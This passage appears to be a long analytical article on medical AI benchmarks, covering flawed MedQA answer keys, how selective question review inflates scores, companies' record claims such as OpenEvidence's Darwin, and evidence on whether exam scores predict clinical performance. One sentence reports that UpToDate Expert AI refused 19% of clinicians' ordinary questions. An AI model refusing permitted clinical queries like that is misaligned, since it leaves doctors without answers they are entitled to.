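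Some of the 107 questions look doubtful on a first reading. One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday functioning, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no. Another question refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In a third, about an emergency, the keyed answer is to check the pulse, but every model chose to assess the patient and call for help. Several MedMCQA questions have garbled options.

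Only 12 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed are in MedQA, while the physicians' votes imply 37 wrong keys there. Both results can be right, because this test misses a wrong key if even one model chooses the recorded answer, whether through ignorance or memory. If each model had an independent 10% chance of doing so, all twelve would avoid the recorded answer only 28% of the time (0.9¹²), and 37 wrong keys would produce about 10 questions that every model missed. The 10% is only an illustration, and the models' errors are not independent.

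The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys for 612 questions. It saw each question with its options and key, but not the models' answers, and chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every objection, and the researchers kept only those the reviewer accepted.

| Questions | Audited | Key or question flawed | Key wrong or outdated |
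|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 19 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 |
| Solved by all twelve (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 125 flawed questions, 100 were ambiguous or had another equally good answer, so only a minority had plainly wrong keys. Excluding all 125 raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it separated two DeepSeek models that had been tied. No doctor checked the verdicts, and Claude Opus 5.5 could make the same mistakes as the models whose answers prompted the audit.

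The random sample of 60 is a useful control because it shows that the auditor did not object to keys indiscriminately. But finding no flaws in 60 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, or roughly 72 of the 1,448 questions that every model "solved", and an audit of missed questions can't find those errors.

The two checks therefore removed different kinds of question. Excluding the 125 flawed questions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 86.83% to 89.87%, so it had matched the key on only 19 of them, or 15%. Med-Gemini had matched the key on more than 80% of the questions that the physicians' votes excluded. The question sets and the reviewers differ, but much of the contrast comes from how questions were selected for review. Reviewers who start from the questions models missed mostly find flaws that lowered models' scores, while a check of every question also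 finds flaws that raised them.

### How the choice of questions to review changes the score

A made-up example shows how much errors in the answer key can affect a score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 70 of which have bad keys. A model that is right on 97% of the 930 sound questions gets 902 of them right. If it also matches the bad key on 20 of the other 70, its score on the original test is 922 out of 1,000, or 92.2%.

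If reviewers who haven't seen the model's answers check every question and find all 70 bad keys, the score becomes 902 out of 930, or 97.0%, which is the model's true accuracy.

Now suppose the reviewers check only the 78 questions the model missed. They remove the 50 with bad keys and leave the 28 sound ones. The 20 undeserved points stay in, so the score is 922 out of 950, or 97.1%. Checking only the misses therefore inflates the score by just a tenth of a point when reviewers make no mistakes.

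Reviewers sometimes reject a sound question, for instance because they find a second option defensible. If they check only the questions the model missed, every such mistake removes one of the model's errors from the count, whereas checking all the questions would also remove some of its correct answers.

| Sound questions that reviewers wrongly reject | Score if they check every question | Score if they check only the misses |
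|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| A quarter | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Half | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| All | No questions left | 100% |

The middle column assumes that reviewers are no more likely to reject questions the model missed than those it got right. They probably are, since questions that are hard for models are often hard for doctors. Before the physicians in Saab and colleagues' study saw the key, their answers overlapped by 51% on questions that Med-Gemini got right and by 36% on those it got wrong. A strict review of every question will therefore also tend to make the test easier.

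Bad keys are still worth correcting, because on the original MedQA a model loses a point for answering a miskeyed question correctly and gains one for repeating the mistake. When two models both score near the top, a few dozen such questions can outweigh every real difference between them. Testers can remove bad questions and still avoid most of the selection effect if they choose which ones to exclude before any model takes the test. If they have to review missed questions afterwards, they can mix in questions that the models got right, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did.

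### Darwin's 660 questions

In September 2026 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, announced a model called Darwin. The company called it the first AI model to achieve a perfect score on MedQA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. OpenEvidence had claimed in 2023 to have the first AI to score above 90% on the USMLE, and in 2025 it claimed a score of 100%, which Fierce Healthcare covered in *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*.

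Darwin's perfect score covers only 660 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, about half. The rest had been excluded, and a second review covered every question that any of the evaluated models had missed. Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reported the scores on the 660 questions without mentioning that the standard test has nearly twice as many.

| Model | Score | Questions missed |
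|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence Darwin | 100% | 0 of 660 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 of 660 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 of 660 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 of 660 |

The usual formula for the margin of error gives zero for a perfect score, which can't be right. A better approach is to ask how often a model with a true error rate *e* would get through 660 questions without a mistake:

(1 − *e*)⁶⁶⁰

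This falls below 5% once *e* exceeds about 0.45%. Darwin's result is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of 99.6%, slightly below Claude Fable 5's score. The two models differed on only two questions, and equally good models would split two such questions 2–0 half the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the six-question lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, since equally good models would split six questions 6–0 only about 3% of the time.

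That calculation leaves out the second review, which resembles the right-hand column of the made-up example. The review was fairer than one limited to Darwin's misses, because it also covered the rivals' misses. The reviewers did not excuse every miss, or the rivals would also have scored 100%. But the review could not catch a wrong key that all the models had matched, because only missed questions were reviewed. If Darwin missed any questions at first, they must have been removed or given a new key, because its final score was 100%. OpenEvidence was testing its own model, and different rulings on two questions could have removed Darwin's lead over Claude Fable 5.

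The first round of exclusions probably had a larger effect. It removed 613 questions, or 48% of the test, which is hard to attribute to flaws alone. When the physicians voted on the same questions, the strict rule excluded 7.4% and the looser one at most 20.9%. If the looser figure is a fair guide, OpenEvidence's set leaves out at least 340 questions that a majority of physicians would have accepted. A company may reasonably want to keep only questions that are beyond dispute, but those are likely to be easier than average.

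The competing models' scores fit that explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% on the full test in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family, scored 99.1% on the 660 questions. The models and test setups differ, so the gap only roughly indicates the effect of removing questions. Part of it would come from removing questions with wrong answer keys, which corrects the score, and part from removing hard questions, which inflates it.

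Nananukul and Kejriwal's results also show that a model can score 100% on half of MedQA and do much worse on the whole test. All twelve of their models answered the same 668 questions correctly, including Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 67.5% on the full test. A test made of only those questions would be slightly larger than OpenEvidence's, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, would score 100% on it. OpenEvidence did not choose its questions that way, since its rivals still made mistakes on them. But the gap between 100% on a selected half and the 96.0% that o1-preview scored on all 1,273 questions is not evidence of four points of progress.

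Few outsiders can repeat the test, because OpenEvidence has released Darwin only as a research preview for partner institutions and researchers. Darwin also beat the same rivals on three other benchmarks, and those results don't depend on MedQA's answer key. According to Healthtech Analytics, the company's caveat about its scores concerned clinical use. The company said the benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use such tools to support their own judgement.

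### A near-perfect score on the original test

A score close to 100% on all 1,273 questions, graded with the original answer key, would be more suspicious than Darwin's score. A model that scored 99.5% would miss only 6 questions. If the key is wrong on 37 questions, the model would have to match the key's wrong answer on at least 31 of them. Correct medical reasoning should lead to a different answer on most of the 37, and random guessing would match the key on about nine.

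The model would most likely have learned the recorded answers, either from MedQA itself or from the preparation websites its questions came from. It might instead have picked up the question writers' habits, including advice that is now out of date, and so repeated their mistakes without having seen those questions. The physicians might also have been wrong about many of the 37 keys. Testers could help distinguish these explanations by rewriting the 37 questions with new wording and a new patient but the same medical facts. A model that had memorised the answers should then give the recorded answer less often. If it kept choosing that answer, specialists would need to check the key again.

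The wrong preliminary key on the Brazilian exam was a natural test for memorised answers. Outside testers could use MedQA's wrong keys in the same way on any model they can access, because matching a wrong answer is better evidence of memorisation than matching a right one.

The highest published scores on the full test are below the suspicious range. A model that scores 96% misses about 51 questions, so its answers could have differed from all 37 wrong keys, but the total doesn't show whether they did. Med-Gemini scored 91.1%, yet it seems to have matched more than half of the keys that the physicians judged wrong.

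## Companies compete for the top score, from MedQA to harder tests, 2023 to 2026

Testing a model on MedQA is cheap and quick, and it requires no one's permission. Five runs of the test questions through o1-preview cost about $500, and the result is a single percentage that fits in a headline. On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study that tested several AI products on 500 MedQA questions. Five days later, Kang and Dulout (2026), in *System Health Leads the Industry in Accuracy on MedQA*, announced that their company's product had answered 487 of 500 questions correctly, or 97.4%. Despite the paper's title, the product was tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kang and Dulout had drawn their questions from the public dataset using the *Nature Medicine* study's random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

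A company can also choose which rivals to include, and often runs their tests itself. In May 2025 Pathway, a Montreal company that makes an AI tool for doctors, announced a score of 96% on "a validated set" of USMLE questions, without identifying the set. Three months later, Vera Health's *Comprehensive Performance Evaluation of Vera* (2025) put Pathway at 94% and Vera's own product at 97.5%. With Pathway's own figure, the lead would have been 1.5 points instead of 3.5. On MedXpertQA, a harder test, Vera Health compared its product with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. It had access to a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which it tested on another question set in the same paper.

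The companies are competing for the same doctors. OpenEvidence, whose search tool is free to US clinicians and carries advertising, rose in value from $1 billion in February 2025 to $12 billion in January 2026, according to *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026). Fierce Healthcare reported that OpenEvidence sued Pathway in 2025 for theft of trade secrets and filed a similar suit against Doximity, a professional network for physicians. Doximity then bought Pathway for $63 million.

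### OpenEvidence's first record, 2023

In July 2023 OpenEvidence announced that its AI was the first to score over 90% on the USMLE. The company tested it on the official sample exam from 2022, excluding questions with images, which left 94 questions for Step 1, 109 for Step 2 and 122 for Step 3. OpenEvidence (2023) said these 325 were the exact set that Kung and colleagues had given ChatGPT, and took them from that team's spreadsheets after correcting one recording error. The sets may not match exactly, since Kung and colleagues' published Step 1 scores imply 119 questions rather than 94.

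OpenEvidence focused its announcement mostly on errors, claiming 77% fewer than ChatGPT, 31% fewer than Google's Med-PaLM 2 and 24% fewer than GPT-4. These figures imply an error rate of about 9.3% for OpenEvidence, or roughly 30 of the 325 questions.

| Rival | Rival's score | "Fewer errors" | Gap in points | Gap on 325 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59% | 77% | 32 | About 103 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | 31% | 4 | About 14 |
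| GPT-4 | About 88% | 24% | 3 | About 10 |

The claim of "24% fewer errors" than GPT-4 was based on a lead of ten questions. The margin of error for a score of 90.7% on 325 questions is 3.2 points either way, slightly more than the gap between the two scores. GPT-4's score also came from plain prompts rather than Medprompt.

The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 has a more basic fault, because Google had never tested that model on the sample exam. Its 86.5% was a MedQA score. OpenEvidence acknowledges this in its post and lists differences between the two tests, including that about half of MedQA's questions are labeled Step 1. The company says it is "unable to directly compare" the two systems, yet it gives the 31% in the post's opening paragraph.

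Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, defended the wording in the press release, arguing that OpenEvidence was right to compare relative numbers of errors because errors in medicine do disproportionate harm. Relative error rates can be useful, but only if both systems answer the same questions and the gap is larger than chance would explain. Only the comparison with ChatGPT came close to meeting both conditions. The release also cited an estimate that medical errors were the third leading cause of death in the United States, but a wrong answer on a sample exam is very different from a mistake in treating a patient.

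### Perfect scores, 2025

OpenEvidence (2025) announced on 15 August 2025 that it had created the first AI to score 100% on the USMLE. The release refers to an "official" exam and links to an explanation of every answer, but does not name the question set or give the number of questions.

Rivals' announcements suggest that OpenEvidence probably used the text questions from the official sample again, perhaps without one that it considered faulty. In December 2025 a dental company also claimed a perfect score, in Trust AI's *Isaac OneHealth Achieves Perfect 100% on Medical Licensing Examination* (2025). It said it used the same 324-question benchmark as OpenEvidence, which is one question fewer than OpenEvidence's 2023 set. Vera Health's results fit that older set exactly. Its scores of 97.9%, 98.2% and 96.7% on the three steps correspond to 92 of 94, 107 of 109 and 118 of 122, and its overall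 97.5% to 317 of 325.

Trust AI called these the most challenging questions in the exam, but the official sample, if that is what they are, covers ordinary questions from each step. The questions had also been free to download for three years. A company could have trained on them or tuned its system until it made no errors on them, and the announcements don't rule out either. By the end of 2025, a perfect score no longer distinguished a general medical system from one built for dentists. Kang and Dulout say their company's product has also achieved one.

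GPT-5 scored 97% in OpenEvidence's own test, which would be about ten mistakes in 324 questions. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that the result was "strictly applicable" to helping future doctors prepare for the exam, and agreed that a USMLE score was not the best way to judge the product in a clinic.

An outside team tested the product on MedQA only a month after the announcement, and it got 89.6%. MedQA's flawed questions, which would limit even a perfect model to between 94% and 97%, explain some of the difference from the announced perfect score, but at least four points remain unexplained. The system in the August announcement was new, and the public website may still have run an older one. Familiarity with the sample questions may also have contributed to the perfect score.

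### General models against doctors' tools

The outside team worked at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot of a long-established medical reference service. This was the *Nature Medicine* study that System answered within five days.

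On 500 randomly chosen MedQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. Gemini answered 39 more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a far larger gap than chance would produce. The general models also did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate on 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades written answers against physicians' checklists. GPT-5.2 scored highest on those items.

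For the third test, the team took 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private GPT chatbot while working. It collected answers from the five systems and from Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, which made 1,800 sets of ratings. The raters could also add notes, and the team later sorted the notes on low-scoring answers by type of error.

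| System | Mean rating (1 to 4) | Notes on missing safety information | Notes on disorganised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 3 | 1 |

Two tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, did about as well as a free summary on a search page. The systems did not differ measurably in how often raters flagged harmful or invented content. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the three general models.

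OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". The notes only partly support this. They record 13 disorganised answers, but also 12 that left out safety-critical information and 15 that were otherwise incomplete. If an answer leaves out a warning, the doctor doesn't benefit from the system having that information. The counts are rough because writing a note was optional and the team devised the categories afterwards.

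The raters often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although most disagreements were between neighbouring marks. But over many answers, all twelve raters rated the general models above the clinical tools. If each rater had been equally likely to prefer either group, the chance of all twelve preferring the general models would have been 1 in 4,096.

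### Objections from the reviewers and the companies

The team's December 2025 submission included only the MedQA and HealthBench tests. One reviewer found the design circular because OpenAI had made HealthBench, an OpenAI model did the grading, and an OpenAI model scored near the top. The reviewer also pointed out that both question sets were public, so the general models could have trained on them, and that no physician had looked at the answers. The journal's editor asked for a test free of contamination and for blinded clinicians. The team responded by adding the 100 hospital questions. It also replaced the single grader with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

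These were still three of the systems under test. In the second round, the reviewer accepted the vote as an improvement but wanted the human ratings to be the main evidence, and added, "We are being played by the tech companies." Vishwanath and colleagues agreed and described HealthBench as supplementary in the final paper.

Another objection was that the team sent questions to the general models through programming interfaces but typed them by hand into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions and length limits could affect the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical tools offered no such interface. They declined the reviewer's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, because doctors see those differences too.

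The test dates also weaken the MedQA result. The team collected OpenEvidence's MedQA and HealthBench answers in September 2025 and UpToDate's in November. For the revised paper, it tested newer versions of the general models in February 2026 but kept the clinical tools' old answers. The gap of up to five months was long enough for models to improve. The general models could also search the web, where MedQA's questions and answers are available. The 97.4% and 89.6% therefore compare a newer model with an older one, and the newer one could have looked up the answers. Neither problem affects the hospital questions, which had never been public and which the team gave to the current version of every system.

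OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the company accused the team of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". OpenEvidence said that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, stood by the results and said that the team had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and the hospital required. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the sample, because the team had published the marking scheme and some example questions but not all 100. Any private test has this drawback, but a public one would have invited the complaint about contamination.

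OpenEvidence also criticised the benchmarks in a post quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*. It argued that other models had already seen the MedQA questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style. Both points have some merit, but OpenEvidence had publicised its own scores on older public exam questions for three years. Vishwanath and colleagues had similarly told the reviewers that developers of clinical tools themselves advertise such scores.

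Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, considered the hospital questions the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that overall ratings favour general models because they write more fluently. The source of the questions may also have favoured these models, because clinicians had chosen to ask a GPT chatbot these questions and might have taken others to a reference tool. Even so, the ratings are better evidence than anything in the companies' announcements. They support a modest lead of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale for general models in February 2026.

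A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead instead. According to Spichak, none of the preprint's authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

### MedXpertQA's ten options

Once MedQA scores had little room left to rise, companies began to advertise results on harder tests. MedXpertQA, released in early 2025, keeps the multiple-choice format. Its 4,460 questions cover 17 specialties. A little over half are text only, and the rest include images.

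The developers started with more than 37,000 questions, many from specialty board exams. They removed questions that existing language models reliably answered correctly, then used human candidates' recorded answers to remove those that people found easy. They also removed near-duplicates. Language models then reworded the remaining questions, so that memorising the originals would help less, and added wrong options to the text questions until each had ten options. Medical experts reviewed the results.

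Ten options make guessing less profitable. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest among *m* options, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Adding options also makes partial knowledge less useful. In the chlamydia question, a reader who can rule out lupus and syphilis has a one in two chance of guessing correctly, but with ten options, ruling out two would leave a one in eight chance. Adding options reduces the benefit of guessing only if the new options are plausible and their machine-written wording doesn't reveal that they are wrong.

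Filtering puts the models that helped to select the questions at a disadvantage, because the developers threw out many that those models could answer. Some of the gap between the models of 2024 and their successors therefore comes from how the test was made. Vera Health's product scored 62.2% on 500 of the text questions in August 2025, and the paper compared this with 37.3% for OpenAI's o3 Mini and 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* still placed MedXpertQA's reasoning questions among the hardest in its collection.

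### Physicians' checklists

HealthBench drops the answer options altogether. OpenAI released it in May 2025 with 5,000 health conversations, each ending in a message that the model has to answer. For these conversations, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, according to a summary of *HealthBench*. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A grading model reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets, and the score for the conversation is

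points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. As a made-up example, suppose a doctor describes the man with pain on urination and asks for advice in one short paragraph. The checklist might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names chlamydia as the most likely cause | 10 |
| Recommends a genetic test of the urine | 7 |
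| Advises testing or treating his girlfriend | 5 |
| Keeps to one short paragraph | 3 |
| Recommends starting treatment for lupus | −8 |

The positive points add up to 25. An answer that names chlamydia and recommends the test, but leaves out the girlfriend and is a page long, earns 17 of 25, or 68%. If it also recommends treating lupus, its score drops to 9 of 25, or 36%. On MedQA, both answers would have earned the full point for choosing A.

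The example also illustrates OpenEvidence's complaint about grading answers on their format. The length of the answer is worth 3 of the 25 points, or 12%, though it has no bearing on the diagnosis. OpenEvidence cited an answer that it said scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. A doctor who asks for an email may well want the header, but a ranking of medical tools can then depend partly on how well they follow formatting instructions.

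Models soon had less room to improve on HealthBench as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, and o3, OpenAI's best model when the test came out, scored 60%. In 2026 OpenAI followed it with *HealthBench Professional*, which has 525 tasks of the kind clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote each conversation using OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, and three or more physicians drafted and revised each checklist.

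ChatGPT for Clinicians had the top score in OpenAI's paper, 59%, according to Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects results. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 47.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8%. The test was built from conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, so it may favor that product, even if nobody intended it to.

Outsiders overtook it within weeks. Wizwand lists three versions of a system called MDIA, all dated May 2026. Version 1.0.41 scored 57.75%, version 1.0.50 scored 61.66% and version 1.0.53 scored 62.72%. The system may have improved that quickly, but repeated scoring on the same 525 public tasks also increases the risk of overfitting. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, another collection of results, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 66.0%. The models' own developers reported all four scores on that page, and nobody had verified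 them.

### Counting harm and omissions

NOHARM assesses what might happen to a patient if someone followed a model's advice. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues introduced it in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), using 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. The lists contain 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Physicians gave each action three ratings, 12,747 in all, for how appropriate it was and how much harm it could do.

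A model can then make a harmful error, by recommending something that would hurt the patient, or an error of omission, by leaving out something the patient needs. In the chlamydia case, recommending drugs that suppress the immune system would be a harmful error. Giving the correct diagnosis without mentioning tests for other infections could be an error of omission, which an exam question would never reveal.

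Lazarus reports that omissions made up 76.6% of the harmful errors for the four systems tested in July 2026, but the 2025 paper gives the same percentage for 31 earlier models, so the figure may not describe the newer ones. A model can reduce its omissions by recommending more, at the risk of recommending something harmful. Med-PaLM's long answers showed this trade-off in 2022.

The July round tested Doximity Ask, OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and Doximity Ask came first. Nadler disputed the result in an email to Lazarus, saying that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests and that NOHARM had not been peer-reviewed.

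Lazarus does not report a reply from the researchers or say what the re-test involved, so it is hard to judge the complaint. A second attempt is reasonable if the first failed for a technical reason. It is unfair if the company had seen the cases in between, because it could have stored them or adjusted its system to them. Even without that, keeping the better of two attempts raises a score. If repeated scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of *s*, the better of two is on average

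*s* / √π ≈ 0.56 *s*

above the true value. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a little over 1 point, which can be enough to change the order at the top.

Nine days before Lazarus's article appeared, OpenEvidence had publicised the same study in a press release, with a headline stating that physicians chose its product "over every other AI chatbot combined" (OpenEvidence, 2026). That finding was about which tools the physicians in the study chose to consult. OpenEvidence presented it as a sign of trust, but it is evidence of popularity, which NOHARM's safety ranking did not measure. OpenEvidence also called the study independent and named Stanford and Harvard in the headline, while Nadler dismissed the study in his email for lacking "the basic table stakes requirement in medicine".

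### Darwin on the harder tests

OpenEvidence competed on all of these tests again in September 2026 with Darwin, the model that scored 100% on a selected half of MedQA. The company also announced first place on three other benchmarks, Fierce Healthcare reported.

| Test | Darwin's score | Questions or cases used | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 72.8% | Not stated in news reports | Vera, 62.2% (500 questions) |
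| HealthBench Professional | 82.7% | 410 of 525 | Claude Fable 5, 66.0% |
| NOHARM | 87.2% | 30 cases | Doximity Ask first in July |

Two of the three scores again come from part of a test. OpenEvidence left out 115 of HealthBench Professional's 525 tasks, or 22%. If Claude Fable 5's own reported score of 66.0% covers all 525, the model would have had to average about 6% on those 115 to equal Darwin's 82.7% on the other 410. That is very unlikely, so the choice of tasks can't account for Darwin's whole lead. The rest could come from better medicine, a different grader, more searching, or a system tuned to checklists of this kind.

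The NOHARM score is much less certain. It is an average of 87.2% on 30 cases, so the margin of error could be as large as 12 points either way. The margin is probably smaller, because cases can earn partial credit, which makes scores vary less than if each answer were simply right or wrong. But a lead of a few points could easily disappear on another 30 cases.

OpenEvidence compared Darwin with the same three rivals as on MedQA, according to Healthtech Analytics. One was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may not have been Google's strongest model, since Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. The rivals did not include Doximity Ask, OpenEvidence's most direct competitor, which had won the July round of NOHARM. OpenEvidence said it was comparing Darwin with foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, and Doximity Ask falls outside that definition.

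OpenEvidence objected to MedQA and HealthBench in June and to NOHARM in July. By September it was advertising first place on MedQA, HealthBench's successor and NOHARM, and calling MedQA a fully independent benchmark. Other companies have since publicised results on the newer tests too. In November 2026 Medscape, a medical news and education company, publicised strong results on HealthBench Professional and a second version of NOHARM, along with its own evaluation framework, ClinVal.

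## Whether exam scores predict clinical performance

Besides the written exam, licensing boards rely on candidates' medical school training, where they examined patients under supervision and their teachers could fail them. The exam tests only part of that preparation. A language model has had none of the rest, so the same score may be weaker evidence of how it would perform with patients.

### What an exam assumes about the candidate

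Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has established it for exam questions given to language models. The paper compares the USMLE to the SAT, an indirect measure of success at college. Exam boards refined such tests over decades by observing how people perform.

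A person who can diagnose chlamydia from a written case can usually also ask the patient about recent partners and notice that he looks ill, so the board doesn't have to test every skill. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. GPT-4 scored 19 points lower when it had to interview a simulated patient instead of reading the case, and García-Hidalgo found a correlation of only 0.40 between how hard questions were for candidates and for models.

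Psychologists' standard checks on a test include whether its scores predict an outside outcome, such as later success on the job, and whether its questions cover the whole field. Researchers have studied the first of these for the USMLE. Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to run such checks on AI benchmarks. Most research doesn't run them. In the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models, 60% of the studies used public benchmarks built from exams.

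Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer made a similar case in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. Raji also co-wrote the paper with Alaa, so the two criticisms are not independent. In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, she said that exam scores had raised expectations that were now leading people to try these systems on real patients. She thinks researchers use exams mainly because they are the easiest medical tests to get. The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, calls for better evidence that the benchmarks measure what their makers intend.

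The usual defense of exams is that they are cheap and repeatable, and that their scores are easy to compare. Alaa and colleagues accept this, and expect benchmarks to remain the "most frictionless" way to evaluate new models, since most researchers can't deploy a model in a hospital. An exam can also screen out weak models, even if a good score doesn't prove clinical skill. Qiao Jin uses the 60% mark this way.

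### Exam questions matched to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues used records from a large academic medical center to test directly whether exam scores predict clinical performance. They matched each MedQA question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis to ten notes written by doctors that had the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then gave seven models both the questions and the real cases.

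The team also calculated how often each model was right on a real case when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. The last column below is not in the paper. It gives the figure for questions the model got wrong, which follows from the other three if they all cover the same questions. If *p* is the MedQA score, *r* the score on real cases and *α* the score on real cases after a correct exam answer, it is

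( *r* − *p* *α* ) / (1 − *p*)

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, exam question right | Real cases, exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | About 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | About 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | About 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | About 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | About 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | About 39% |
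| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | About 11% |

Alaa and colleagues compared the second and third columns of scores, found little difference, and concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success on similar real cases. But the overall score on real cases already includes the cases matched to correct answers, which make up three quarters of the total for PMY MedLlama. The last two columns are a better comparison, and they show that five of the seven models did at least 17 points better on cases whose exam question they had answered correctly than on the others. MedQA therefore had some relevance to the real cases, although some diagnoses may simply be easier in both settings.

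The MedQA score was much worse at ranking the models. Across the seven, its correlation with the score on real cases is about −0.06. GPT-4's results lower the correlation because it often gave no answer to the hospital notes, which may reflect caution more than a lack of knowledge. Without GPT-4, the correlation is still only about 0.2, though six models are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

The exam questions and real cases were also only roughly matched. Two patients with the same diagnosis can have little else in common, and the notes contained far more medical detail than the exam questions, much of it irrelevant to the decision. The models had no answer options for the real cases. None of the seven was a reasoning model, so the result can't be assumed to apply to the systems that score 96%.

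### A correlation across 85 models

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) looked for the same link in published research. They collected 702 results for 85 models on 195 clinical tasks, from studies published between January 2023 and January 2025. Just over half of the results were for OpenAI's GPT models. For each task, they compared how the models ranked with how they ranked on various benchmarks, then averaged these comparisons across tasks, giving larger studies more weight.

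MedQA predicted the order best, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is weaker evidence about clinical work than it sounds, because MedQA was partly predicting scores on other exams. Two thirds of the "clinical" results came from multiple-choice questions, and 39% came from quizzes or board exams.

| Kind of task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
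|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management of a patient | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 0.28 | 13 |

The correlation was 0.76 for tasks based on board exams and 0.54 for tasks based on descriptions of patients. It was lowest for extracting information, a task that hospitals might well give to a language model.

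Among models from 2023 and 2024, MedQA scores predicted clinical performance only slightly better than scores on other benchmarks, including some unrelated to medicine. The correlation with clinical performance was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. Much of MedQA's correlation with clinical performance therefore probably reflects a model's general ability.

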